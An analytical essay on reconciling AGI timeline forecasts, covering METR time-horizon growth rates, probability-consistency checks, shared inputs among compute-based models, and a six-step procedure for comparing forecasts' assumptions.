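Metaculus has separate questions for "weak" and "strong" AGI, which it settles by checking whether systems meet listed capability thresholds. Sarma and colleagues note that some of these include robotics. A system could therefore meet the panel's definition, which covers only non-physical work, and fail a Metaculus question. It could also pass a fixed list of tests without outperforming professionals in every office job. Neither event implies the other, so forecasts can consistently put either one first. Readers can't check a date attributed only to "Metaculus" against another forecast until they know which question it answers.

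The AI Futures Project's dates are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, while the panel's forecast allows for regulation, wars and shortages of money. The project's dates are also for an automated coder rather than AGI. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them only slightly earlier.

Even forecasts of the same milestone would not be directly comparable if one assumed that nothing would slow development and the other did not. Suppose a model gave a 90% chance of AGI by 2039 if nothing slows development. The panel's unconditional chance is about 20%. Anyone who accepts both must believe that the chance of unhindered development is at most 0.2 / 0.9, or about 22%. That implies at least a 78% chance that something will slow AI down, an estimate that neither forecast includes.

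### The growth rates implied by the panel's answers

The panel also forecast 80% time horizons, the task lengths at which METR's fitted curve gives an AI model an 80% chance of success. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April 2026. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave even odds that it would reach eight hours by 2030.

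An increase from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours is log₂(3.4/1.5), or 1.18 doublings, in 8.4 months. An increase from 3.4 hours to 8 hours is another 1.23 doublings, in about 42 months if "2030" means the middle of that year. The table gives the doubling times for all three groups, assuming the two questions are about the same measure.

| Group | Horizon at end of 2026 | Even odds of eight hours | Doubling time until end of 2026 | Doubling time afterwards |
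|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 15 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 89 months |

For the experts, the later doubling time ranges from 29 to 39 months, depending on which point in 2030 is used. Their two medians therefore imply that progress will become four to five and a half times slower once 2026 ends. The two answers can both be right, because growth can slow, but the slowdown is visible only when they are compared. It is also much sharper than the one calculated earlier from OpenAI's smallest spending plan, which lengthened the doubling time from seven months to 12.

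The questions may not use quite the same measure, however. The Forecasting Research Institute presents both as forecasts of METR's benchmark, but describes one target as an 80% time horizon and the other as 80% success on tasks requiring "8 hours or more". A model with an 80% horizon of exactly eight hours succeeds less often on longer tasks. If its success rate fell with task length as steeply as METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, it would complete about 73% of 16-hour tasks. It would need a horizon of perhaps 15 hours to average 80% on tasks from eight hours up to METR's longest, at about 30 hours.

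Under this stricter reading, the experts' later doubling time falls from 34 months to about 20, and the superforecasters' from 15 to about 9. The experts still predict a large slowdown, but the superforecasters predict only a mild one. The two questions also differ in format, since panelists gave a horizon for a fixed date in one and a date for a fixed horizon in the other. The AI Impacts surveys show that format can move answers by many years.

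On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts' end-of-year prediction had nearly come true in under three weeks. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours in about February 2027. For it to take until mid-2030, the doubling time would have to be 36 months, or 21 months if METR's estimate for Mythos were double the true value. The 2030 date therefore depends on a slowdown, even after a generous allowance for measurement error.

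### Automated consistency checks

A reviewer can do such calculations by hand for a few published answers. Language models can answer far more forecasting questions, so researchers can automate the test. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) scores the consistency of a model's answers to logically related questions, such as whether an event will happen and whether it won't.

The score is the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against the model's probabilities. The bettor trades with a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader that adjusts its price as people buy or sell. At the scale the method uses, a bettor who moves the price of an event from f to p makes ln(p/f) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) dollars if it doesn't. These amounts can't both be positive, so no single bet can guarantee a profit, but a set of bets on related questions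 can.

Suppose the model gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b. The bettor moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, and chooses p so that the total profit is the same whether or not the event happens. This guaranteed profit is

V = −2 · ln(√(a · (1 − b)) + √((1 − a) · b))

If a and b add up to 100%, V is zero. The model fails the check when V is 0.01 or more, which means a guaranteed profit of at least one cent.

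| Event | Its opposite | Total | V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 48% | 96% | 0.002 | Pass |
| 55% | 55% | 110% | 0.010 | Fail |
| 60% | 60% | 120% | 0.041 | Fail |
| 1% | 95% | 96% | 0.016 | Fail |

The first and last rows are both four points short of 100%, but V is about ten times higher in the last. Near zero, a few points can be the difference between a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in 20 chance. V therefore penalizes a gap of the same size heavily in forecasts of rare events and fairly lightly near even odds.

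The same calculation works when one event implies another. For the AI Impacts averages of 34.7% and 12.3%, the guaranteed profit is about 7.5 cents, more than seven times the limit. This is less than the 22 cents calculated earlier because the market maker's price moves against the bettor during the trade, while the earlier tickets had fixed prices.

Researchers can run such checks at once, without waiting for the forecast date. This matters for AGI forecasts, because most of their dates are decades away. A failed check also proves that the forecasts could be more accurate. A common measure of accuracy is the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Suppose a reviewer replaces both AI Impacts averages with 23.5%, the value halfway between them. The total squared error falls in all three possible cases:

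| By 2043, machines can do | Error with the original averages | Error with 23.5% for both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither every task nor every occupation | 0.136 | 0.110 |
| Every occupation but not every task | 0.890 | 0.640 |
| Both | 1.196 | 1.170 |

The improvement is certain but small in two of the cases. If machines can do both by 2043, the corrected forecast will still have been badly wrong.

Passing every coherence check does not make a forecast accurate. If one forecaster gives both events a 1% chance and another gives both 99%, each is coherent, but at least one will be badly wrong. Experts' answers can also be coherent but consistently underestimate the pace of progress, which only a comparison with results can reveal.

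## Forecasts that agree because they share sources

When forecasts made by different methods point to the same decade, their agreement looks like evidence. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and argue that "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal". The median date on Metaculus, for example, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

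This argument works only if the methods go wrong for different reasons. If they share a faulty measurement, their agreement only makes the fault harder to notice.

Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors, and that compute-based forecasting has "few independent models and modelers". They count technology companies' spending on AI as another signal, but warn that the biggest spenders often make the boldest predictions, so the spending and the predictions reinforce each other. They also cite an "independent European policy assessment" that found AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, but RAND published the assessment, and by their own account it reviewed the same evidence.

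### From brain estimates to takeoff models

Most compute-based forecasts build on an idea from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and asked when computers would match it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg used the same approach around 2000. All three assumed that the software would follow once the hardware was good enough.

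In 2020, Ajeya Cotra replaced that assumption in a report on "biological anchors". She estimated how much compute it would take to train a human-level system, not just to run one. Her anchors were the brain's computing power, the computation a brain performs over a lifetime, and the computation in all of natural selection. She then projected when someone could afford that much compute, allowing for better algorithms. Her results still depended on estimates of the brain's computing power, which vary by orders of magnitude depending on what researchers count.

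Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, uses Cotra's probability distribution for the training requirement unchanged but replaces her account of growth. His model allows more spending on the largest training run and lets AI speed up research on chips and algorithms. It also allows that huge amounts of compute for running AI could bring full automation sooner.

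Epoch AI's GATE model estimates the training requirement much as Cotra does and adds a model of the wider economy. Epoch's Direct Approach estimates the requirement from scaling laws instead of comparisons with the brain, but still needs projections of investment, hardware and algorithms.

| Forecast | Basis for the compute requirement | Main drivers of progress | Median or central date |
|---|---|---|---|
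| Moravec, 1988 | Running a brain | Cheaper hardware | 2010, revised in 1999 to 2040 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Training a brain-like system | Spending, hardware, algorithms | About 2050 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Cotra's distribution | The same, plus AI research by AI | 2043 |
| Direct Approach, 2026 settings | Scaling laws | Spending, hardware, algorithms | About 2033 |
| GATE, 2025 | Cotra's method | The same, plus automation of the economy | 2034 |

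Davidson's report puts the median from Cotra's framework at 2053, ten years after his own median. Both forecasts use the same training requirement, so the whole gap comes from his changes to the growth assumptions, and any error in the requirement affects both dates.

The people overlap too. Jaime Sevilla and Eduardo Roldán of Epoch AI programmed Davidson's model and later co-wrote GATE. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland all commented on Davidson's report, and the AI Futures Project says his model inspired many of its modelling choices. The project's newer model bases its target on METR's time horizons instead of the brain, but keeps the idea that AI speeds up AI research.

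Forecasters who share a framework can still reach different dates. One forecaster who changed the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to more plausible values got a median of about 2030. A critic asked why anyone should trust a method that can give 2030 or 2050 equally well, and suspected that the forecaster had started from an intuition about the date. The forecaster replied that working with the model had changed that intuition. If the critic is right, forecasters who share intuitions will reach similar dates even with different models.

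### The correction from 2040 to 2030

According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's estimates of some key parameters were far off, and correcting them moves the model's median from about 2040 to about 2030. A single run with Davidson's chosen settings gave about 2040, slightly earlier than the median in his report. Sarma and colleagues attribute the same ten-year shift to applying newer trend data to compute-based models, citing a single analysis that changed two inputs.

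| Inputs to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| Effective compute grows 12-fold a year, not 2.5-fold | Late 2034 |
| Training requirement of 2 × 10^32 operations, not 10^36 | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The final figure of about 2030 is an average over scenarios that run from 2026 to 2035.

The growth rate of effective compute strongly affects the forecast date. Davidson's median requirement was 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, and the largest training run he mentions had used about 3 × 10^24. Effective compute would take 29 years to close that gap if it grew 2.5-fold a year, but 11 years if it grew 12-fold. The full model gives different dates because its growth rate isn't constant.

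The 12-fold figure comes from Epoch AI's trend data. The lower requirement comes from a guess, based partly on METR's RE-Bench, that AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. So the compute-based model's forecast moved to 2030 because of data from Epoch AI and METR. But Sarma and colleagues list trend extrapolation as a separate method, and name Epoch AI and METR as the organisations that practise it. The two methods' forecasts moved together partly because the compute-based model now takes its inputs from trend extrapolation.

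Before the correction, the shared input had the opposite effect. Compute and algorithms also improved faster than Cotra had assumed, and in 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040. A reader who took her original date and Davidson's as two separate reasons to expect AGI around mid-century would have counted the same underestimate twice. Correcting it justified changing both dates, but to the extent that growth had been faster all along, the change doesn't mean AGI came closer in the meantime.

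### METR's horizons as a common input

METR's measurements have become a second shared source. Both methods in the *AI 2027* timelines model started from them, so its two medians were less independent than they might seem.

Current estimates of how fast time horizons double are also similar. Kokotajlo uses four months and Lifland four and a half. The UK AI Security Institute gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and Anthropic gives roughly four in *When AI builds itself*. These estimates mostly rely on the same METR series, so their agreement does little to confirm the rate. If METR overestimates how long humans take on long tasks, as its own sensitivity study suggests, the error affects all of them.

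What each group adds to METR's data varies:

- The UK AI Security Institute runs its own cybersecurity tasks. A faster trend there is separate evidence, though only about one field.
- Anthropic has internal records of how its staff and models work. Outsiders can't check most of them.
- The AI Futures Project adds its own judgements and an extrapolation of company revenue, which is a separate source. Its figures for coding uplift come partly from Anthropic and METR.
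- The Forecasting Research Institute collects opinions and doesn't measure AI systems. Its panel predicts METR's horizons, so METR supplies the yardstick for those answers. A flaw in the yardstick affects the panel's AGI dates only if panelists relied on it when they chose them.

### What five correlated forecasts are worth

Statisticians have a simple way to express how much correlated forecasts add. Suppose n forecasts are equally accurate, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two. The average of all n is then as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasts:

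effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If n forecasts have independent errors, each with variance s², the error of their average has variance s²/n. A correlation of r between each pair of errors multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1) · r, because averaging doesn't cancel the part the errors share.

For five forecasts with r = 0.8, the effective number is 5 / (1 + 4 · 0.8) = 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. If each forecast has a typical error of ten years, averaging five independent forecasts would reduce the error to 4.5 years, but averaging these five reduces it only to 9.2. Adding more forecasts with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

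Adding one forecast whose errors are unrelated to the others' would help much more. If it is as accurate as the others and gets 46% of the weight, the effective number of forecasts rises from 1.2 to 2.2. In a plain average of all six, it would get only a sixth of the weight, and the effective number would be 1.6.

Such forecasts are hard to find. Sarma and colleagues suggest using a 2021 model, also by Davidson, as an outside check because it relies on neither comparisons with the brain nor scaling laws. It estimates the chance of AGI from how often past attempts at transformative technologies succeeded. Its basic version points to the middle of the century, but some versions that account for the rapid growth of compute in AI research point to the 2030s. These earlier dates therefore depend on the same trend as the other compute-based forecasts.

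The value of r is rarely known, but a forecaster who can separate the error due to shared inputs from all other error can estimate it roughly. If shared inputs typically put a date off by eight years and everything else puts it off by four, r = 8² / (8² + 4²) = 0.8. But those figures are themselves judgements, and real forecasts differ in accuracy, with some pairs more closely related than others.

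### Evidence of shared errors

Measuring r directly would take a long record of resolved forecasts from the same people or models. No such record exists for AGI dates because AGI hasn't arrived, so the available evidence is indirect.

Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI that found experts' predictions indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed. They also describe a tendency for people to predict AGI in 15 to 25 years no matter when they make the forecast, though they warn that the data for this are limited. Such a habit would give forecasters a common error even if they used different evidence.

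The AI Impacts surveys only partly fit the pattern. The median forecast put machines that can do every task 45 years away in 2016 and 38 in 2022, both well outside the range. It fell to 24 years in 2023 and about 18 in the newest survey. Researchers may have responded to real progress, or they may have shifted their answers into the familiar range.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after months of structured discussion. This is evidence against simple herding, but people who disagree can still share an error. For example, forecasts of AGI in 2040 and 2060 would both be too late if it arrived in 2030.

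The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may soon provide a small test. All three of its groups predicted 80% horizons between 3 and 3.5 hours for the end of 2026. If the horizon is far above 3.5 hours in December, all three will have made the same mistake, although a single question couldn't establish r.

### When shared evidence helps

Forecasters who share good evidence can all be right. Weather services use many of the same observations, and one that ignored a satellite to make its forecast more independent would lose useful information. So would a forecaster of AI progress who ignored METR's data. The correlation between their forecasts matters when a reader counts agreement as extra evidence.

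Forecasters can also correct mistakes by reading one another's work. Two outside readers did this for the *AI 2027* timelines model. The AI Futures Project gives another example, Kokotajlo's examination of a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI. Sanders's median estimate of the compute needed to run transformative AI was eight to ten orders of magnitude above GPT-4's. Kokotajlo said this was far too high, and he describes the exchange that followed as productive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of Cotra's approach, was among those who commented on Davidson's report.

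Such corrections can make forecasts both more accurate and more correlated. Suppose shared inputs cause a typical error of four years, and each forecaster's own mistakes cause a typical error of eight. Then r is 0.2, and five forecasts have an effective number of 2.8. If the forecasters correct one another until their own mistakes cause only four years of error, r rises to 0.5 and the effective number falls to 1.7. But the typical error of the five-forecast average also falls, from 5.4 years to 4.4, so a low effective number doesn't mean that the forecasts are bad.

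A shared forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which chip makers used as a common plan because any company that fell behind it would lose ground to competitors. Forecasts of AGI may do the same if they attract the investment that compute-based models assume. If investors then lost confidence, many of those forecasts could turn out to be too early at once.

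## A procedure for reviewing a set of forecasts

Each of the seven cases involved a different kind of conflict, and reviewers needed different material to find it.

| Case | Conflict | Check that exposed it | Material needed | How far the result moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's growth curve | Same horizons, different curve or fit window | Refit the curve and compare it with later models | Published data | 13 months between fit windows, for a one-month horizon |
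| Changed tests | Scores from different tasks or scoring rules treated as one series | Sensitivity analysis | Results for each task | Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to as little as 5 h 20 min |
| *AI 2027* timelines model | Code differed from its description | Read the code and run a backcast | Code | One median moved 27 months later, nine of them because of a bug |
| Computing power | Trend needs more compute than spending plans provide | Recalculate the trend from the plans | Text and data | Four years at 50% success and seven at 80%, on 2025 plans |
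| Training data | Two scaling laws gave opposite advice | Repeat the experiments and refit the law | Training runs, and data recovered from a chart | Data needed for 100 times the compute rose from 3.5 to 10 times |
| Surveys | Answers broke the laws of probability | Compare answers about nested events | Published answers | 69 years between two dates that should be equal or in the opposite order |
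| Shared sources | Forecasts counted as independent shared inputs | Trace each input to its source | Text and model documentation | New inputs moved one model from about 2040 to about 2030 |

The last column mixes dates, horizons and amounts of data, so it doesn't rank the cases by importance. Finding the bug in the *AI 2027* model required the code, but published documents were enough to find the survey gap and the shared inputs. A reviewer can therefore start with the text and ask for data or code when a result depends on something the text leaves out.

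### Six steps

1. List the assumptions in a table, with a row for each assumption and a column for each forecast. Note whether each value comes from the headline, the text or the code.
2. Mark the blanks. A model with no variable for compute still assumes something about compute. If the reviewer fills a blank by inference, the table should say so.
3. Convert everything to common units and definitions. If two targets have no agreed conversion, state the one used and who chose it.
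4. Look for assumptions that cannot all hold. Check pairs first and then larger groups, because three assumptions can conflict even if any two are compatible.
5. Rerun the forecasts with harmonised inputs, changing one input at a time before changing them together.
6. Report the disagreement that remains, its size, and the assumptions behind it.

The checklist by Li's team supplies most of the rows for scaling laws. Automated consistency checks can do part of the fourth step when the forecasts are probabilities.

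### Three forecasts in one table

The next table applies the first two steps to the plain extension of METR's trend, the compute-slowdown forecast and the AI Futures Model. It uses the time-horizon version of that model, on which the AI Futures Project based its early 2026 update.

| | METR's trend | Slowdown forecast | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One-month horizon (167 hours) | One-month horizon (hours not stated) | Automated coder |
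| Success level | 50% | 50% and 80% | 80%, with a one-year horizon (Kokotajlo) |
| Fit window | 2019–2025 | 2018–2025, OpenAI only | Mostly since 2024, by judgement |
| Growth function | Exponential, doubling every 207 days | Horizon growth proportional to compute growth | Superexponential in effective compute |
| Compute path | Blank | OpenAI's 2025 projection, then its 2029–2030 growth rate | The project's own projection, with growth slowing |
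| Research feedback | Blank | Excluded | Included |
| Condition | The trend continues and carries over to real software work | No software-only singularity | Unclear at the time |
| Median or central date | Mid-2029 | 2033 at 50% | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |

The two blanks under METR's trend are for issues that METR considered but left out of its calculation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* says that compute limits could slow the trend and that automated research could speed it up.

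Whitfill and colleagues don't state in the text of the slowdown paper how many hours their month contains. A calendar month of 730 hours would take 2.1 more doublings to reach than METR's month of 167 working hours, or about 15 more months at the old pace. They probably use METR's definition, because they also get 2029 when they extend the simple trend.

The AI Futures Project left the AI Futures Model's condition unstated until it clarified it in a later update. None of the three forecasts includes a model of the supply of text, so adding a row for training data would reveal another gap. The AI Futures Model implicitly assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would make his dates a little later.

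### Definition or substance

The differences in target and success level are matters of definition. A system with a one-month horizon at 50% could arrive years before an automated coder without contradicting any of the forecasts. The forecasts also depend on different conditions. METR's date holds if the trend continues, and the slowdown date holds if research depends on compute and OpenAI's spending follows its projection. A reader can accept both conditional statements, but the two dates can't both turn out to be correct.

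The slowdown model and the AI Futures Model disagree substantively about research feedback, because the first excludes it and the second depends on it. They can't both be right about the same period, but one could be right at first and the other later. Whitfill and colleagues claim accuracy for the slowdown model only until a software-only singularity begins, if one does.

The compute paths conflict less than the dates suggest, because the AI Futures Model also projects slower growth. In a METR note that approximates the model's path, compute grows 2-fold a year in 2030 and 1.25-fold a year by 2058. Whitfill's team has published a web app that converts any compute path into time horizons, so a reviewer could enter the same path for both forecasts.

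Two substantive disagreements remain. The first is over the current doubling time, which is about seven months on METR's trend and four months according to Kokotajlo. The second is over whether later doublings take less time.

### The same target for all three

To compare the dates, we can apply Kokotajlo's requirement of an 80% horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) to every forecast. Each forecast starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026, so reaching the requirement takes 10.7 doublings. The 10% in the last column comes from the April 2025 model.

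| Current doubling time | Doubling time stays constant | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 75 months (May 2032) | 47 months (January 2030) |
| 4 months | 43 months (September 2029) | 27 months (May 2028) |

METR's trend is at the top left, and a simplified version of Kokotajlo's forecast is at the bottom right. Their published dates were about a year apart, but the dates are four years apart when both forecasts use the same target. METR's earlier date was for a much easier target, which hid most of the disagreement.

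The bottom-right date is close to Kokotajlo's published median partly by luck, because the calculation leaves out slower compute growth and faster research, both central to his model.

How much each assumption contributes to the four-year gap depends on the order in which the reviewer changes them. If the reviewer changes the doubling time first, it accounts for 32 of the 48 months and the growth function for 16. In the other order, the growth function accounts for 28 months and the doubling time for 20. The reviewer can report both orders or their average, which is 26 months for the doubling time and 22 for the growth function.

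The reviewer has to update the compute path in the slowdown forecast. Under OpenAI's $665 billion plan from early 2026, the earlier calculation gave a doubling time of seven months until the end of 2027 and about 12 months afterwards. Models would then reach the one-year horizon in September 2035, 40 months later than on METR's trend. If the doubling time starts at four months and lengthens by the same proportion, the delay is only 15 months, because fewer doublings remain when the slowdown begins. The effect of the compute path therefore depends on the current doubling time, which is disputed.

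### Eight parameters instead of 33

Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) is a precedent for the rerun. It reduces the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to eight and lists seven differences between the two models. The work took about 15 hours.

Kwa removed the time horizon because the results are so sensitive to how fast its doubling time shrinks. His model instead tracks f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

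f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀ / E)^v)

Here E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads. When AI can do a fraction f of the tasks, people work only on the rest, so their labour counts 1 / (1 − f) times as much. That is twice as much when f is 50% and 100 times when f is 99%.

Going from 50% to 99% automation requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor could be anywhere from about 1,000 to about 240 million. The range is much narrower in years, because the model starts with algorithms improving fivefold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, which together multiply effective compute by 13 each year. At that rate, growth by a factor of 1,000 takes 2.7 years, and growth by a factor of 240 million takes 7.5 years.

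The median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in the note's introduction and mid-2032 in its list of observations. Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. He also thinks that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

The agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kwa took his parameter ranges partly from other timelines models and partly from asking around. He also thinks a backcast isn't feasible, since AI automated little research before 2025. The list of differences is useful even if the date is wrong, because a reviewer can use it to choose which assumptions to vary. Six of the seven differences make the simple model more cautious or leave something out. The other, which lets compute substitute more easily for labour,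 makes its dates earlier.

### Tournament forecasts in Epoch's Direct Approach

In an earlier comparison, Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, used answers from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as inputs to Epoch's Direct Approach model. The tournament ran for four months in 2022 and had 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts).

The target was transformative AI, which the tournament's follow-up survey defined as world output in one year exceeding the previous record by more than 15%. The table converts the growth in algorithms from powers of ten into yearly factors.

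| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median date from the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2070 from the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
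| Chance by 2070 when asked directly | not asked | 3.75% | 16% |

The superforecasters' inputs moved the median by 29 years. Growth in spending had the largest effect, closely followed by progress in algorithms.

But the inputs explain only part of the disagreement. Epoch's 76% is 72 percentage points above the superforecasters' direct answer of 3.75%, and changing the inputs accounts for 23 of those points. For the experts, it accounts for 11 of 60 points. The rest must come from differences the comparison didn't remove. The participants may have doubted the model itself or its estimate of the compute required, or expected a long delay between building such an AI and seeing its effect on world output.

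The inputs also didn't match exactly. The tournament asked about algorithms for classifying images, while Epoch's figure covered language and vision. Epoch's ranges were 80% intervals, but the tournament's ran from the median 5th percentile to the median 95th. The post gives two ranges for Epoch's estimate of algorithmic progress, 1.6 to 4.5 times in one table and 2.2 to 5.6 times in another, though both tables give the same median date of 2036.

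Hadshar doesn't say what the comparison cost. The comparison reused answers from the tournament and took about 50 runs of the model. Results varied from run to run, so the published figures are averages of five runs. The analysis excluded three results later than 2100 as probable glitches.

### Climate models and assumption-based planning

Climate and energy researchers have compared models in this way for decades. In a 2018 study by Kenneth Gillingham, William Nordhaus and colleagues, six teams ran their climate-economy models with the same sets of values for population growth, productivity growth and the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. Uncertainty about these inputs mattered more than differences in the models' structure.

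This is nearly the opposite of the tournament result, where most of the disagreement remained after the inputs changed. A reviewer therefore can't assume that harmonising inputs will make forecasts converge. The main difficulty in the climate study was coordination, because each team had to run its own model many times. AI forecasters could do the same, but few have models that can use one another's inputs.

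Once a reviewer has found an assumption, they can use assumption-based planning to decide what to do with it, a method James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed around 1990 for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions behind an existing plan and pick out those that are "load-bearing", meaning the plan would have to change if they failed, and "vulnerable", meaning they could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime. They then choose signposts that would warn of a failure, actions to prevent it, and actions to prepare for it.

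The method produces a list of weak points and responses, so it has no error rate to compare with a forecast's. It takes staff time but needs no model or code.

Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers similar to signposts. Planners would revisit their longer timelines if AI independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or if more than 50% of AI research becomes substantially automated. The second trigger needs a precise measure. Kwa's model assumes that AI could already automate 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, so the trigger may be close, depending on how planners count tasks.

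The harmonised forecasts also provide a signpost, the 80% horizon at the end of 2027. It would be about 11 hours if the doubling time stays at seven months and 62 hours if it stays at four. If the doubling time starts at four months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would be about 310 hours. To tell the last two apart, METR would need tasks much longer than the 30-hour ones in its early-2026 suite. The slowdown forecast can't be distinguished from METR's trend by then, because the slowdown won't have started. Its signpost is how fast training compute grows in 2028.

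### Language models as reviewers

Language models could fill in the table much faster than people, but no published test appears to measure how often they miss or misstate a forecast's assumptions. An error rate from general question answering wouldn't be enough, because the reviewer needs to know what a document leaves out.

The available evidence is anecdotal. GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus drafted most of the RAND review, and neither the models nor the human researchers who checked the text caught its mistake about the survey question on occupations. Kwa once had Claude collect the AI Futures Model's equations from its website. The summary looked reasonable to him but left some terms undefined, possibly because Claude couldn't read the whole page.

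Researchers could build a proper test from forecasts whose faults are known, such as the April 2025 model. They would have to count invented assumptions as well as missed ones, and make sure the language model hadn't seen the published critiques.

Even if a language model rarely made mistakes, people would still need to check the table it filled in. A table of seven assumptions for three forecasts has 21 entries. If the model gets each entry right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the whole table is correct only 34% of the time.

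### Where the procedure can mislead

Reviewers see only what forecasters publish. Kokotajlo's estimate of coding uplift draws partly on another researcher's private estimate. Brendan Halstead, who also forecasts with the AI Futures Model, lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60% because the model seemed overconfident. A reviewer who reruns the model can reproduce the 70% but not his reasons for lowering it.

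Tables can also make forecasts look more precise than they are. The harmonised dates above are given to the month, although METR's usual factor-of-two error in the starting horizon can move them by up to seven months. The 10% figure is a guess. Using 5% instead moves the bottom-right date from May 2028 to December 2028, and using 15% moves it to December 2027. Guesses and measured values look the same in a table, so each entry should show whether it is a measurement, a judgement or the reviewer's inference.

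Harmonising can also remove a real disagreement. If a reviewer gave all three forecasts a four-month doubling time, the dates would move closer together, but only because the reviewer had taken a side. It is safer to harmonise definitions and settled facts, and to show the result for each disputed value.

Changing one assumption may also require changing another. Kokotajlo has said that if he switched to exponential growth, he might also have to change the time horizon he requires for an automated coder, because he would be interpreting time horizons differently. A reviewer who changes only the growth function gets a date that no one has forecast. Before publishing that date, the reviewer can ask the forecaster which other inputs would have to change along with the growth function.
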